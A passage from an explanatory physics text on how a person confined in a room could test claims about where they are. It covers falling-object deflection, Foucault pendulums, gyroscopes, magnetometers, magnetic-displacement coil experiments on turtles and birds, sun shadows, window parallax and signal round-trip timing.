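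The main difficulty is releasing the ball without pushing it sideways. A two-metre fall lasts 0.64 seconds, so a hand moving sideways at ten centimetres a second shifts the landing point by six centimetres, as much as the rotation of a wheel with a two-kilometre radius would. In *Project Hail Mary*, Grace's test tube would have landed eight centimetres to one side in a 100-metre wheel, but he couldn't have noticed because he pushed it off the table. A better method is to hang a steel nut from a thread, wait until it is still, mark the floor directly beneath it and burn through the thread. The thread shows the true vertical even if the floor slopes.

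The air turns with the wheel, so it drags the ball spinward and reduces the deflection. The effect is slight for a steel nut falling two metres but large for a table-tennis ball, and a draught can push a light ball in any direction.

A person with nothing to drop can test for rotation with their own body. *Artificial Gravity* (Cramer, 1987) explains that turning the head quickly in a rotating room makes the floor seem to tilt, because the fluid in the inner ear is moving while the room rotates. Running also changes a person's weight. On a 100-metre wheel whose rim moves at 31 metres per second, someone running at three metres per second becomes about 20 percent heavier when running with the spin and about 18 percent lighter when running against it.

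### The whiskey on Ceres

Television can give a subject the wrong idea of what to look for. In the science fiction series *The Expanse*, people live inside Ceres, a large asteroid that engineers have set spinning. When a detective there pours a whiskey, the stream bends strongly sideways.

The physicist Jacques Distler checked the scene in *Coriolis* (2016). He takes the detective's level to be a third of the way from the centre of Ceres to its surface, which makes the radius about 158 kilometres. His formula is the short one above with a 5 percent correction for the asteroid's own gravity. Whiskey that falls 16 centimetres should drift by about a thousandth of that, or 0.15 millimetres. The drift on screen is about a thousand times too large. For a stream to move sideways as far as it falls, the wheel would need a radius of about 40 centimetres.

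Even in the 100-metre wheel, a drink poured from a height of 16 centimetres drifts by only six millimetres. Someone who remembered the scene might therefore see a straight stream in a real habitat and wrongly conclude that the room wasn't spinning. A longer drop is a much better test because the deflection grows faster than the height.

### The same drop on Earth

A ball dropped from a tower on Earth lands slightly east of the point directly below, ahead of the rotation. The top of the tower is further from the Earth's axis than the base, so it moves east faster, and the ball keeps that extra speed as it falls. In a rotating wheel, a hand holding the ball is nearer the axis than the floor and moves more slowly, so the ball lands behind the point below the hand.

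For a 100-metre tower at the equator, the extra speed is 7.3 millimetres per second and the fall lasts 4.5 seconds, which suggests a shift of 3.3 centimetres. This is too much, because the direction of the Earth's pull changes slightly as the ball moves east, and the pull then slows its eastward motion. The correct figure is two-thirds as large, or 2.2 centimetres. Away from the equator it shrinks with the cosine of the latitude:

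d = ⅓ × Ω × cos(latitude) × √(8h³/g)

At 45 degrees this comes to 1.55 centimetres. *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth* (2010) gives the same figures, rounded, for a tower in Bologna where the seventeenth-century astronomer Riccioli dropped balls.

The shift is very hard to measure. Isaac Newton and Robert Hooke tried in 1679 and 1680 and failed, according to *The Coriolis Effect Further Described in the Seventeenth Century* (2016). Roehner (2011), in *How can one detect the rotation of the Earth "around the Moon"?*, lists later attempts:

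| Place and year | Height | Balls dropped | Measured shift east | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna, 1791 | 78 m | not given | 18.9 mm | 10.7 mm |
| Hamburg, 1802 | 76 m | 32 | 9.0 mm | 8.6 mm |
| Freiberg, 1831 | 158 m | 106 | 28.4 mm | 27.5 mm |
| Boston, 1903 | 23 m | 946 | 1.5 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Bremen, 2005 | 145 m | 120 | 26.4 mm | 23.0 mm |

Roehner's own prediction for Freiberg is 29.0 millimetres, but he places the town nearly three degrees too far south. All five shifts are to the east, as predicted, but the agreement in Freiberg may be partly luck. Roehner estimates that turbulence scattered those balls by about 44 millimetres, which would make the uncertainty in their average 4.4 millimetres, ten times what the experimenter stated. The Bremen balls fell in a vacuum, but their average still differed from the prediction by more than twice the average's stated error.

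The Earth's rotation shifts a falling ball too little to detect in an indoor drop. In London, a two-metre drop shifts it by 0.04 millimetres, less than the width of a hair. A ball that lands on its mark is therefore good evidence against a rotating wheel of ordinary size, but it can't distinguish the Earth from an accelerating rocket.

Roehner tried to enlarge the effect with a slower fall. Halving the speed halves the Coriolis acceleration but doubles the time, and because the sideways shift depends on the time squared, the shift doubles. He let a 255-gram cylinder, barely denser than water, sink one metre through a tank in about 40 seconds. Over 40 falls, the average shift was 2 millimetres east, give or take 0.8, against an expected 1.8. Currents left over from earlier falls were a serious problem, and waiting only a minute between runs doesn't leave the water still enough for a convincing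 result.

Leftover currents affect which way a sink or bath drains far more than the Earth's rotation does, in London and Sydney alike. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) gives the Coriolis acceleration of a person walking at five kilometres an hour as 0.0002 m/s² at most, about a fifty-thousandth of g. Water moving toward a plughole at a tenth of that speed has a tenth of the acceleration. A bath in London turns with the Earth about its own vertical only once in 31 hours. If filling the bath has left the water circling once a minute, that swirl is more than 1,800 times faster, and it stays dominant because both motions speed up together as the water nears the drain. The Earth's rotation determines the direction only in a wide, symmetrical tank that has stood for a day or so.

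### A pendulum whose swing turns

In 1851 the French physicist Léon Foucault hung a 67-metre pendulum in Paris and showed that the line of its swing slowly turned. The easiest place to understand this is the North Pole, where the bob swings back and forth along a fixed line while the Earth turns beneath it at 15 degrees an hour. Someone standing there sees the line turn clockwise. Elsewhere, only the part of the rotation about the local vertical turns the floor under the pendulum, so the rate is

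15° per hour × sin(latitude)

The pendulum's line of swing turns by 11.8 degrees an hour in London and by a third of a degree an hour in Singapore. At the equator it doesn't turn, and in the southern hemisphere it turns anticlockwise. A working Foucault pendulum can therefore be evidence against a claimed latitude as well as a claim to be in space.

Most museum pendulums are tens of metres long, but *A Short Foucault Pendulum Free of Ellipsoidal Precession* (Schumacher and Tarbet, 2009) describes one short enough to fit in a room. It has a copper bob of about 2.5 kilograms on three metres of plastic garden-trimmer line. The line is clamped above a levelled aluminium plate and passes through a tight, sharp-edged hole in it. A subject could copy these parts, then tie the bob to one side with thread, wait for it to settle and burn the thread to release it, because pushing the bob by hand would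 send it round an oval.

Ovals are the chief danger, because an oval swing turns by itself even in a room that isn't rotating. If the oval is a long and b wide, both measured from its centre, and the pendulum has length L and period T, the unwanted turning in radians per second is

(3/8) × (2π/T) × ab/L²

If a three-metre pendulum swings 16 centimetres to each side, an oval path only 3.9 millimetres wide should make the swing turn as fast as the Earth's rotation does at 40 degrees latitude. The oval can double the turning or cancel it, depending on which way the bob goes round. Schumacher and Tarbet could easily release the bob so that the oval was well under a millimetre wide, but within two or three minutes it had grown enough to mask the Earth's effect. They blame uneven stresses in the line first, then an uneven support, then iron objects near the magnet in the bob.

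They solved the problem with a magnetic coil under the pendulum. It pushed the bob outward just after it passed the centre, with a delay that made the sideways part of the push cancel the oval's turning. Over several days, the pendulum turned at an average of 9.85 ± 0.15 degrees an hour, compared with a predicted 9.76 for Pittsburgh. When they deliberately shortened the delay by about 20 percent, the rate varied with the direction of the swing.

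A subject without a coil can use that variation to recognise a fault. The Earth turns the swing at the same rate whatever direction it starts in, whereas the effect of a fault in the support depends on the direction. The subject should therefore start the pendulum along several different lines and note which way the bob goes round any oval. A longer line also helps, since doubling the length reduces the unwanted turning nearly sixfold if the oval stays the same size. But accuracy doesn't depend on length alone. Roehner notes that Foucault's giant pendulum was accurate to no better than a few percent and that Heike Kamerlingh Onnes built a short, fairly accurate one for his doctorate in 1879.

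A pendulum in a spinning wheel shows no Foucault turning, because the axis of rotation is parallel to the floor, as it is at the Earth's equator. But apparent gravity spreads outward from the hub, so the pendulum swings slightly slower along the direction of spin than across it. If a three-metre pendulum in the 100-metre wheel starts on a diagonal between these directions, its swing opens into a circle within about a minute. A subject who looked only for a steady turn of 12 degrees an hour might blame the circular motion on a bad support.

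### What gyroscopes measure

The oldest kind of gyroscope is a spinning wheel in a mount that lets its axle point in any direction, as Science Feedback's *How we know Earth is round, not flat* describes. The axle keeps its direction in space while the room turns around it. In a toy, friction in the bearings tilts the axle far faster than the Earth turns, so the test needs a well-made instrument.

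Optical gyroscopes have no spinning parts. They send two beams of light in opposite directions round a closed path. If the path is turning, one beam has to go slightly further to get back to the starting point, which has moved on, and the other slightly less far. This is the Sagnac effect. In a ring laser, the light is generated in the loop itself, so the difference in path makes the two beams differ in frequency, and together they produce a beat:

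beats per second = 4AΩ/(λP)

where A is the area of the loop, P its perimeter and λ the wavelength. A square one metre on each side, lying flat in London and using red light of 633 nanometres, gives about 90 beats per second from the Earth's rotation alone. A fibre-optic gyroscope sends light through a long coil of glass fibre and compares the waves as they come out. The effect is small: for a kilometre of fibre in a coil ten centimetres across, the Earth's rotation shifts the waves by at most a sixty-thousandth of a wavelength. Electronics can measure that, and both types are standard in high-end navigation, according to *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026). The largest ring lasers do far better still. The work that *A 3D passive ring gyroscope for seismology* (2026) cites includes measurements of variations in the Earth's rotation rate and of the slow wobbling of its axis.

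A phone's gyroscope contains a tiny silicon mass that vibrates back and forth. When the phone turns, the Coriolis acceleration makes the mass also move at right angles to its vibration, and the sensor measures that sideways motion. It can easily detect the rotation of the 100-metre wheel, which turns at 18 degrees a second, but some models are more reliable than others. *Distributed network of smartphone sensors* (2025) found that a Fairphone 4 on a rotating table gave correct readings at any distance from the axis, while a Redmi 10A was reliable only when the axis passed through its sensor. So a subject should test the phone on a turntable first.

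The Earth's rotation is much harder for a phone to detect. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* gives gyroscope readings from a motionless Sony phone, which should have shown only the Earth's rotation of 15 degrees an hour. One axis read about 1,160 degrees an hour, roughly 77 times that rate, and over 55 minutes the reading drifted by another 63 degrees an hour. The phone also recalibrates its gyroscope automatically when it is lying still, which removes any slow, steady rotation along with the error, so a subject needs an app that shows the raw readings.

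Reversing the sensor cancels most of the error. In *Detection of the Rotation of the Earth* (2012), a hobbyist pointed one axis of a cheap gyroscope chip north for a minute and then south for a minute. Turning the chip round reverses the sign of the Earth's contribution but not of the false reading, so subtracting one average from the other leaves twice the Earth's contribution. The difference was 0.0065 ± 0.0015 degrees per second, and the expected value was 0.0064. The noise in a single reading was about 20 times larger than the Earth's rotation, but averaging the 5,880 readings from each minute reduced it. The same hobbyist had previously failed with recordings lasting hours, because drift overwhelmed the signal. Two minutes of data are still weak evidence, since drift between the two runs could also produce a difference. Repeating the runs in the order north, south, south, north cancels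 any steady drift.

*Underwater MEMS Gyrocompassing* (2024) describes the Earth's rotation as detectable by only a few high-end sensors, which seems to conflict with this result, but the paper concerns vessels that need an accurate heading from a chip they can't keep turning round. Better chips can detect the rotation without being turned. *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023) measured a drift of about 0.2 degrees an hour in a professional unit after about four minutes of averaging. In *Cusp-singularity-enhanced Coriolis effect for ultrasensitive chip-scale gyroscopes*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a vibrating silicon disk to reach a drift of 0.035 degrees an hour, more than 400 times smaller than the Earth's rate.

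In *Diffusion denoiser-aided gyrocompassing*, Ben-Arie, Engelsman and colleagues (2025) reduced heading errors by 26 percent with a neural network that removes noise from gyroscope readings. They trained it on simulated signals containing the Earth's rotation. This is reasonable for a vehicle on Earth, but a subject testing whether the rotation exists shouldn't use such a filter, because its training could bias the result toward finding rotation.

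### What the gyroscope should read

| Where the subject is | Expected rate | Direction of the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Room in London | 15.04° per hour | north, tilted 51.5° above the horizontal |
| Room in Singapore | 15.04° per hour | north, almost horizontal |
| Craft in low orbit that keeps one side to the Earth | about 4° per minute | at right angles to the orbit |
| Wheel of 100 m radius | 18° per second | parallel to the floor, across the direction of spin |
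| Non-rotating ship in deep space | 0 | none |

The Earth turns once in 23 hours and 56 minutes relative to the stars, which is slightly more than 15 degrees an hour. The angle between its axis and the horizontal equals the latitude, so a gyroscope distinguishes London from Singapore far more clearly than a pendulum clock or a kitchen scale does. When the gyroscope lies flat on a table, the most rotation its horizontal axes can detect is 9.4 degrees an hour in London and 15 in Singapore. A subject who doesn't know where north is can take readings in eight directions round the table and look for the largest.

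The figure for low orbit is based on the height of the International Space Station, which Hall (2020), in *Artificial Gravity*, gives as about a twentieth of the Earth's radius. An orbit at that height takes about 91 minutes, and a craft that keeps the same side toward the Earth turns once in that time. People float both in such a craft and in deep space, so a scale can't distinguish the two, but a gyroscope can detect the craft's rotation.

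Suppose someone tells the occupant of the London basement that the room is a cabin in a starship, far from any planet, and that the engine provides the weight. Disproving this with the gravity gradient would take a very good gravimeter, but a gyroscope would show the room turning at 15 degrees an hour when it shouldn't be turning at all. If the crew replied that the ship was turning slowly, they would have to explain why each turn takes 23 hours and 56 minutes and the rate never changes. Unless the designer has hidden the rotation by mounting the whole room on a platform that turns the other way, the gyroscope reading makes the starship claim very hard to believe.

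A gyroscope reading of zero can also suggest that a room supposedly in London is really in a rocket, but a gyroscope chip can read zero on Earth too. This happens if its sensitive axis lies east to west or if the phone has recalibrated itself. The subject can test the chip by taping it to the hour hand of a large clock, which turns at 30 degrees an hour, twice the Earth's rate. If the chip still reads zero, the instrument is at fault and the room may still be turning.

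## Checking a claimed location with a compass, the Sun, a clock and a signal

A gyroscope can reveal a room's latitude but not its longitude, because every place on the same parallel gives the same reading. Suppose the basement might be in Moscow rather than London. Moscow is only four degrees further north and its gravity is about 0.004 m/s² stronger, so it would be hard to tell the two apart with a pendulum or a cheap gyroscope. Their magnetic fields differ more clearly, and a phone can measure the difference. If the room has a window, the Sun provides another check, and if it has a telephone, so does the delay on the line.

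### Declination, dip and strength

Three numbers describe the magnetic field at any place. Magnetic declination is the angle between true north and the direction in which a level compass needle points. Magnetic dip is the angle between the horizontal and the field, and a needle that is free to tilt settles at that angle. The third number is the field's strength. *The US/UK World Magnetic Model for 2025-2030* (Chulliat, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 23,000 to 67,000 nanoteslas (nT) at the Earth's surface.

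The Earth's field is roughly that of a short bar magnet, or dipole, at the planet's centre, tilted about nine degrees from the axis of rotation. Magnetic latitude is latitude measured from the magnet's equator instead of the Earth's. If the strength at that equator is B, then at magnetic latitude m the field has a vertical part of 2B sin(m) and a horizontal part of B cos(m). Dividing one by the other gives

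tan(dip) = 2 tan(magnetic latitude)

The northern end of the magnet's axis meets the surface at 80.8° N, 72.8° W, in the Canadian Arctic. With longitude counted as positive to the east, magnetic latitude is therefore

sin(m) = sin(latitude) × sin(80.8°) + cos(latitude) × cos(80.8°) × cos(longitude + 72.8°)

This comes to 53 degrees for London and 51.5 for Moscow, which is further from the Canadian Arctic. The real field is more irregular. The World Magnetic Model, the standard for navigation in the British and American armed forces, describes it with 336 coefficients, whereas a dipole needs only three. The model gives approximately these values for December 2026:

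| | London | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | 1° east | 12° east |
| Dip | 66.5° | 71.7° |
| Dip from the dipole formula | 69.5° | 68.3° |
| Strength | 49,100 nT | 53,200 nT |
| Horizontal part | 20,000 nT | 17,000 nT |
| Vertical part | 45,000 nT | 51,000 nT |

The dipole formula can distinguish London from Singapore, where it gives an upward tilt of 15 degrees for the north end of the needle. But it puts London and Moscow in the wrong order, so a subject comparing those two cities needs the full model. The British Geological Survey has an online calculator that gives the expected values for any coordinates and date. A subject who expects to need these values should write them down in advance.

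As with gravity, one matching measurement isn't enough to identify a place. According to the British Geological Survey's *UK Magnetic Survey*, the magnetic field's dip varies by about 8 degrees across the United Kingdom and its strength by about 3,000 nT. Parts of Scotland have the same dip as Moscow, but their field is at least 1,000 nT weaker.

The expected values also change with time, because the liquid iron in the Earth's core moves. Spatial Source's *'Three norths' alignment about to end* notes that declination in Great Britain began switching from west to east in 2014, so an old map of London may put magnetic north on the wrong side of true north. Magnetic storms cause brief changes, and NOAA's *State of the Geomagnetic Field* (2025) reports that recent storms moved compass needles by more than 15 degrees at high magnetic latitudes. A subject who gets an odd reading should repeat it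 a day or two later.

### Measuring the field

In the sixteenth century the English instrument maker Robert Norman noticed that needles he had balanced level would tilt after he stroked them with a magnet. A subject can repeat his discovery with a steel knitting needle, a cork and a brass pin. The subject pushes the needle through the cork, then pushes the pin through the cork at right angles to the needle and rests the ends of the pin on the rims of two glasses, so that it acts as an axle. The subject adjusts the needle until it balances level, then strokes it about thirty times in one direction with a magnet, such as one from a loudspeaker. With the magnet well out of the way and the axle pointing east to west, the needle should tilt to the angle of the dip.

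If the axle is 30 degrees out of line, the needle in London will tilt about three degrees too steeply. Poor balance also causes an error, which the subject can largely cancel by magnetising the needle the other way round and averaging the two angles. A home-made needle is probably accurate to within a few degrees, which is easily enough to tell London from Singapore but barely enough to tell London from Moscow.

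A phone is better because it measures strength as well. Its magnetometer reports the field along three axes in microteslas, each worth 1,000 nT. When the phone lies flat on a level table, the z reading is the vertical part and the horizontal part is √(x² + y²), so

tan(dip) = z ÷ √(x² + y²), ignoring the sign of z

Magnets in the phone's own speaker can shift these readings by more than the difference between the two cities. Reversing the phone cancels this error, as it does for a gyroscope chip. The subject takes readings before and after turning the phone, halfway round on the table for x and y, and face down for z. Half the difference between each pair of readings is the corrected value. The phone should return to the same spot each time, and the app should again show raw readings.

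To measure declination, the subject also needs to know where true north is. A gyroscope can show this in a room without a window. If there is a window, a shadow at noon can show it too.

### Steel and wiring

Real basements contain steel beams, pipes and reinforced concrete, which distort the magnetic field. The Earth's field is almost uniform across a room. It changes by 3,000 nanoteslas (nT) over the length of the United Kingdom, which is about 3 nT per kilometre, or roughly a hundredth of a nanotesla across four metres. If a phone's reading changes from one side of the room to the other, something nearby is causing the change.

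A small magnetic object disturbs a compass only at close range. *Evidence for cephalic magnetic map receptors in sea turtles* (Lim, Goforth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field around a magnetic bar five millimetres long was 29,100 nT at two millimetres but negligible at about three centimetres. A screw in the table can therefore ruin a reading that would be fine an arm's length away, but a steel beam can spoil readings for metres around.

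A single wire carrying ten amps of direct current produces a field of 20,000 nT at a distance of ten centimetres, as much as the horizontal part of Earth's magnetic field in London. Mains cables interfere less because the current flows out along one wire and back along its neighbour, and because it alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second. Switching off a lamp or heater during a reading shows whether its wiring affects the compass.

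The subject should take magnetic field readings at a dozen points, well away from walls and floor, and look for a region where they agree. If the readings vary by 5,000 nT from point to point, the subject can't use them to tell London from Moscow, and the variation isn't a sign of fabrication.

### In orbit and on the Moon

The Earth's field extends far into space, so a compass works in low orbit, but its readings change. In a craft that orbits at the height of the International Space Station and passes as far north and south as London's latitude, the field would vary between about 26,000 and 44,000 nT by the dipole formula, rising and falling twice in each 91-minute orbit. If the craft kept one side toward the Earth, the field would also point steeply down in the north, level near the equator and steeply up in the south. An orbit above the equator would produce a much smaller change. In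 a basement the field normally changes by only tens of nanoteslas during a day, so a reading every ten minutes for an hour and a half can distinguish a basement from most low orbits.

The Moon has no global magnetic field. Astronauts measured at most a few hundred nanoteslas from patches of magnetised rock there, less than one percent of the field in London. A compass in a lunar base would point toward whatever magnetised metal was nearby, so its direction would change from one corner of the room to another. If a needle in a supposed lunar base points the same way everywhere, the claim is probably false.

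### Faking the field with coils

Unlike gravity, a magnetic field is cheap to fake. An electric current in a coil of wire produces a field along the coil's axis. The usual arrangement is a pair of identical round coils facing each other, separated by a distance equal to their radius, R. If each has N turns and carries a current I, the field midway between them is

0.716 × μ₀NI/R

where μ₀ is a constant, 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ in standard units. Two coils with a radius of two metres and 50 turns each produce about 22,500 nT per amp. Three such pairs at right angles can produce a field in any direction. To make a room in Moscow pass for London, the coils would have to add a field of only about 7,000 nT, which takes roughly a third of an amp.

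Someone could also fake a lunar base in London. One pair of coils carrying 2.2 amps, lined up with the Earth's magnetic field, can cancel the field at their centre. Lining the room with mu-metal, a nickel-iron alloy that draws the field into itself, would cost more but would remove most of the field throughout the room.

### Turtles and birds in a false field

Biologists use coils like these to give an animal false cues about its location, reproducing the magnetic field of another place while the animal stays where it is. Lohmann, Goforth and colleagues (2022) call this method magnetic displacement in *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*.

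The early experiments used newly hatched loggerhead turtles from Florida, which spend years circling the North Atlantic in warm currents. Researchers tethered each turtle in a tank surrounded by coils that controlled the magnetic field. The turtles swam south-southwest when the field had the dip found at the northern edge of their route, and northeast when it had the dip found at the southern edge. They swam east at the field strength found near North Carolina and west at the strength found near Portugal. Each heading would have kept them in the warm water. Most of these combinations of dip and strength existed nowhere on Earth, so later experiments reproduced both the dip and the strength of the field at three places along the route. The turtles again swam in directions that would have kept them on course.

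Reed warblers, small songbirds that migrate at night, also change direction when researchers change the magnetic field around them. In *Magnetic map navigation in a migratory songbird requires trigeminal input* (2018), Pakhomov, Anashina and colleagues caught birds on Russia's Baltic coast and exposed them to the magnetic field of a site near Moscow, 1,000 kilometres to the east. In *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination alone* (2024), Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues exposed birds in Austria to the magnetic dip and declination of a Russian town 2,700 kilometres away but left the field's strength unchanged. Headings in the table run clockwise from true north, so 90° is east.

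| Experiment | Real field (strength, dip, declination) | Field in the coils | Heading before | Heading in the coils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakhomov and colleagues, 27 birds | 50,118 nT, 70.1°, 5.5° E | 52,175 nT, 71.2°, 10.1° E | 48° | 323° |
| Packmor and colleagues, 12 birds | 48,730 nT, 64.3°, 4.6° E | 48,730 nT, 72.9°, 14.4° E | 169° | 266° |

The birds near the Baltic turned from northeast to northwest, as they should have if they had really been near Moscow. They did this even though they could still see the stars and smell the coast, which were both signs that they hadn't moved. The researchers cut a nerve that carries magnetic information from the head in another 22 birds, and those birds kept flying northeast. Individual headings varied widely in both experiments, so the results describe the average bird better than any particular one.

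The Austrian birds responded to a magnetic field that exists nowhere on Earth. The real field in the Russian town is about 55,500 nT, nearly 7,000 nT stronger than the one the coils produced. The birds may ignore field strength, or they may follow two cues that agree even when the third conflicts with them. A subject with a phone can do better by checking that all three measurements fit the same place.

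A 2025 study in *Nature*, led by the biologist Kayla Goforth, tested whether turtles can learn the magnetic field of a particular place. It measured the turtles' excitement rather than their heading. Captive loggerheads that expect food raise their heads out of the water, open their mouths, flap their flippers and sometimes spin, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery* (2025). The researchers wanted to know whether a magnetic field alone could set off this "turtle dance".

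Bragg's *Sea turtles 'dance' when their superpower leads them to food* describes how the team collected 14 to 16 hatchlings from nests in North Carolina each August from 2017 to 2020. For two months, the turtles sat in buckets of seawater inside a coil system that reproduced two magnetic fields, one from the Gulf of Mexico and the other from near New Hampshire. They spent equal time in each field but got food in only one. Defector's *Are You Entranced By The Turtle Dance* adds that half the turtles got food in the Gulf field and half in the New Hampshire field, so a natural liking for one field couldn't explain the result.

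The team then switched on each field without providing food. About 80 percent of the turtles danced more in the field where they had eaten, with similar results in all five experiments, which used different pairs of places. If 16 turtles danced at random, 13 or more would favour the right field only about one time in a hundred. Four months later, 80 percent of a group of 16 still danced more in the right field, and Scientific American's *The Surprising Importance of This Adorable Sea Turtle Dance* notes that they had not experienced either field in the meantime. The turtles didn't recognise a field that combined the dip of one place with the strength of another, so they are harder to fool in this respect than the Austrian warblers were.

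The turtles were probably not responding to the sound of the equipment. Mackiewicz, Glazener and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption of the sea turtle magnetic map sense by a magnetic pulse*, repeated the food test with 16 turtles and coils about two metres across. The researchers kept the power supplies in another room and ran the coils in every condition, so the sounds were the same throughout. The turtles again danced more in the magnetic field where they had eaten. They danced less after a five-millisecond magnetic pulse about 1,700 times as strong as the Earth's field. A sham pulse, with the same handling but no current, did not reduce their dancing.

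### What a second sensor or a short walk reveals

The animals stayed in the middle of the coils, where the false field was nearly uniform. In the Baltic experiment, the coils added about 2,000 nT, which varied by less than 20 nT across the space where the birds lived. The Earth's field ordinarily varies by more than that in a day, so even an excellent magnetometer would have detected little wrong there.

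Walking further from the centre can reveal the coils, because the field they add weakens with distance. Between the two-metre coils described above, the added field is uniform to one percent within about 60 centimetres of the centre along the axis. It is 5 percent weaker at one metre and 38 percent weaker at two. In the fake lunar base, where the coils have to cancel 49,100 nT, the reading would rise from zero at the centre to 2,700 nT at one metre and 19,000 nT at two. A phone can resolve a few hundred nanoteslas, so it would detect both changes. For Moscow disguised as London, the changes would be about 400 and 2,700 nT, and a phone could easily miss the smaller one.

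A steel beam can also make the reading vary across the room, so this variation doesn't prove that there are coils. To help separate the two explanations, the subject leaves one phone in the middle of the room, puts another near a wall and records both for a day. A beam's effect on each phone stays constant, and a magnetic storm changes both readings by nearly the same amount. If both readings jump at the same moment by different amounts, an electric current has changed nearby, either in hidden coils or in a lift or railway.

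Feeling for warmth or listening for a hum is less reliable. Pakhomov and colleagues wound their coils with two sets of wire and, during the control tests, ran the same current through the two sets in opposite directions. The magnetic fields cancelled, but the coils were just as warm.

### Latitude and longitude from the Sun

With a sunny window or a yard, a subject can find both coordinates from the shadow of a stick. The Sun is highest at local noon, when it is due south for anyone in London or Moscow. Latitude is then

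latitude = 90° − height of the noon Sun + S

where S is the latitude at which the Sun is directly overhead that day. An almanac lists it, and it ranges from 23.4° N in June to 23.4° S (or −23.4°) in December.

Suppose it is 15 April, when S is 9.7 degrees, and the subject is supposedly in London. An upright stick one metre tall casts a noon shadow of 104 centimetres on level ground. The Sun's height is the angle whose tangent is 100 ÷ 104, or 43.9 degrees, so the latitude is 90 − 43.9 + 9.7 = 55.8 degrees north. In London the shadow would have been 89 centimetres. An error of one centimetre changes the latitude by about 0.3 degrees, or 30 kilometres, so the 15-centimetre difference rules out London if the date is right.

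Longitude depends on when noon occurs. The shadow's length hardly changes around noon, so the subject should note a time in the morning and a time in the afternoon when the shadow has the same length, and take the midpoint. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so

longitude east = 15° × (12 − time of noon in hours, by Greenwich time)

If the subject's watch, still on British Summer Time, reads 10:30 at solar noon, Greenwich time is 9:30. The longitude is 15 × 2.5 = 37.5 degrees east, and 55.8° N, 37.5° E is in Moscow. The formula needs no correction in mid-April, but at other times of year the Earth's tilt and its slightly oval orbit shift solar noon by up to 16 minutes. An almanac gives the correction, and ignoring it can cause an error of up to four degrees in the longitude.

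A designer who controls the clocks can hide the difference in longitude by setting them two and a half hours fast. To hide the difference in latitude, the designer needs a false calendar. On 15 April in Moscow, the Sun reaches the height it would have in London about 12 days earlier, so a captive who had lost track of the date might accept a calendar set back by that much. A wristwatch the designer has never touched would reveal the false time, and also the false date if it shows one.

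The light might come from a lamp instead of the Sun. The Sun is so far away that upright sticks a metre apart cast parallel shadows, but a lamp ten metres away can make the shadows spread by almost six degrees.

At night, the height of the Pole Star above the horizon is within a degree of the latitude. It is halfway up the sky in London and almost on the horizon in Singapore. Familiar constellations don't prove that someone is on Earth, because they look the same from the Moon or Mars. In Astronomy Cast's *Am I On An Alien World?*, the astronomer Pamela Gay says that the sky would look the same from anywhere a traveller could reach in a reasonable time. The programme overstates this distance as hundreds of light years. Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, is only nine light years away and would soon move out of place. Gay thinks a familiar Moon shows that the viewer is on Earth, but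 its absence means little, because it may be new or below the horizon.

### A view that shifts with the head

If the window shows mountains or the Earth from space, the view may be a picture on a screen, like the projected Earth in a television hoax. Parallax, the change in an object's direction when the viewer moves, can reveal the screen. Moving sideways by a distance b changes the direction of an object at distance L by about b/L radians. If the screen is 10 metres away, a head movement of 10 centimetres shifts the whole scene by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, slightly more than the width of the full Moon. The same movement would shift a real mountain 10 kilometres away by less than a thousandth of a degree.

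Objects in a real view also shift relative to one another when the viewer moves. If the viewer moves 10 centimetres, a tree 50 metres away shifts by about a tenth of a degree against distant hills, which is enough to see. On a flat screen, the tree and the hills keep the same relative positions.

A subject can measure the distance to the screen with a tape measure and a pen. Standing with one eye exactly a metre from the glass, the subject marks where a "distant" peak or star appears on it, then moves two metres along the window and marks it again. For a real star the marks will be two metres apart, but for a picture on a screen 10 metres from the eye they will be only 1.8 metres apart. In general,

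distance from eye to picture = e × b ÷ (b − m)

where e is the distance from the eye to the glass, b is the distance moved and m is the distance between the marks. The scene has to be still, because drifting clouds or a turning Earth would move the marks too.

Some flight simulators avoid this problem with a large curved mirror that makes the light from each point of the picture arrive in nearly parallel rays, as if from far away. The mirror gives distant scenery the right parallax, but it makes a nearby tree look as far away as the hills. A designer could instead track the subject's head and redraw the picture to match. On an ordinary screen that works for only one viewer at a time, so two people can check for tracking by standing at opposite ends of the window and marking the same peak at the same moment.

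### Timing a reply

Radio waves and light travel at 299,792 kilometres per second, and no signal can go faster. The Moon is 384,400 kilometres away on average, so a question sent from there takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Earth and the answer takes another 1.3 seconds to return. The round trip of about 2.6 seconds varies by roughly one or two tenths of a second as the Moon's distance changes.

A designer can easily add a delay by storing the sound before playing it. If the occupant of a supposed lunar base waits 2.6 seconds for every answer, the other speaker may be on Earth, or in the next room using a recorder to delay the sound. A genuine call can also be delayed, since routing it through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up adds about half a second to the round trip.

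No designer can remove a delay that distance causes. A reply that arrives after t seconds must have come from no further away than

299,792 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

If the supposed lunar base gets an answer in one second, the person answering is within 150,000 kilometres. That is less than half the distance from Earth to the Moon, so either that person isn't on Earth or the base isn't on the Moon.

The reply has to depend on something the designer couldn't have predicted, or a recording could supply it early. The subject can roll dice, read out the numbers and ask a friend to add each one to a secret number that only the two of them know. Without the secret, an impostor nearby could do the sums just as quickly. Repeating the exchange ten times makes reaction time less important, because on the Moon the unavoidable signal delay would add up to 26 seconds.

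Computers can run the same check over much shorter distances. London and Moscow are about 2,500 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to travel between them and back, or about 25 through glass fibre, where light travels a third slower. If a computer in London answers in five milliseconds, the subject is within 750 kilometres of it and can't be in Moscow. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the subject could be in either city. The subject needs a computer whose location is certain and which can sign a fresh random number with a secret key that exists nowhere else. A well-known website isn't suitable, because large sites keep copies in many cities.

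## Testing a world delivered by headset, motion platform or film

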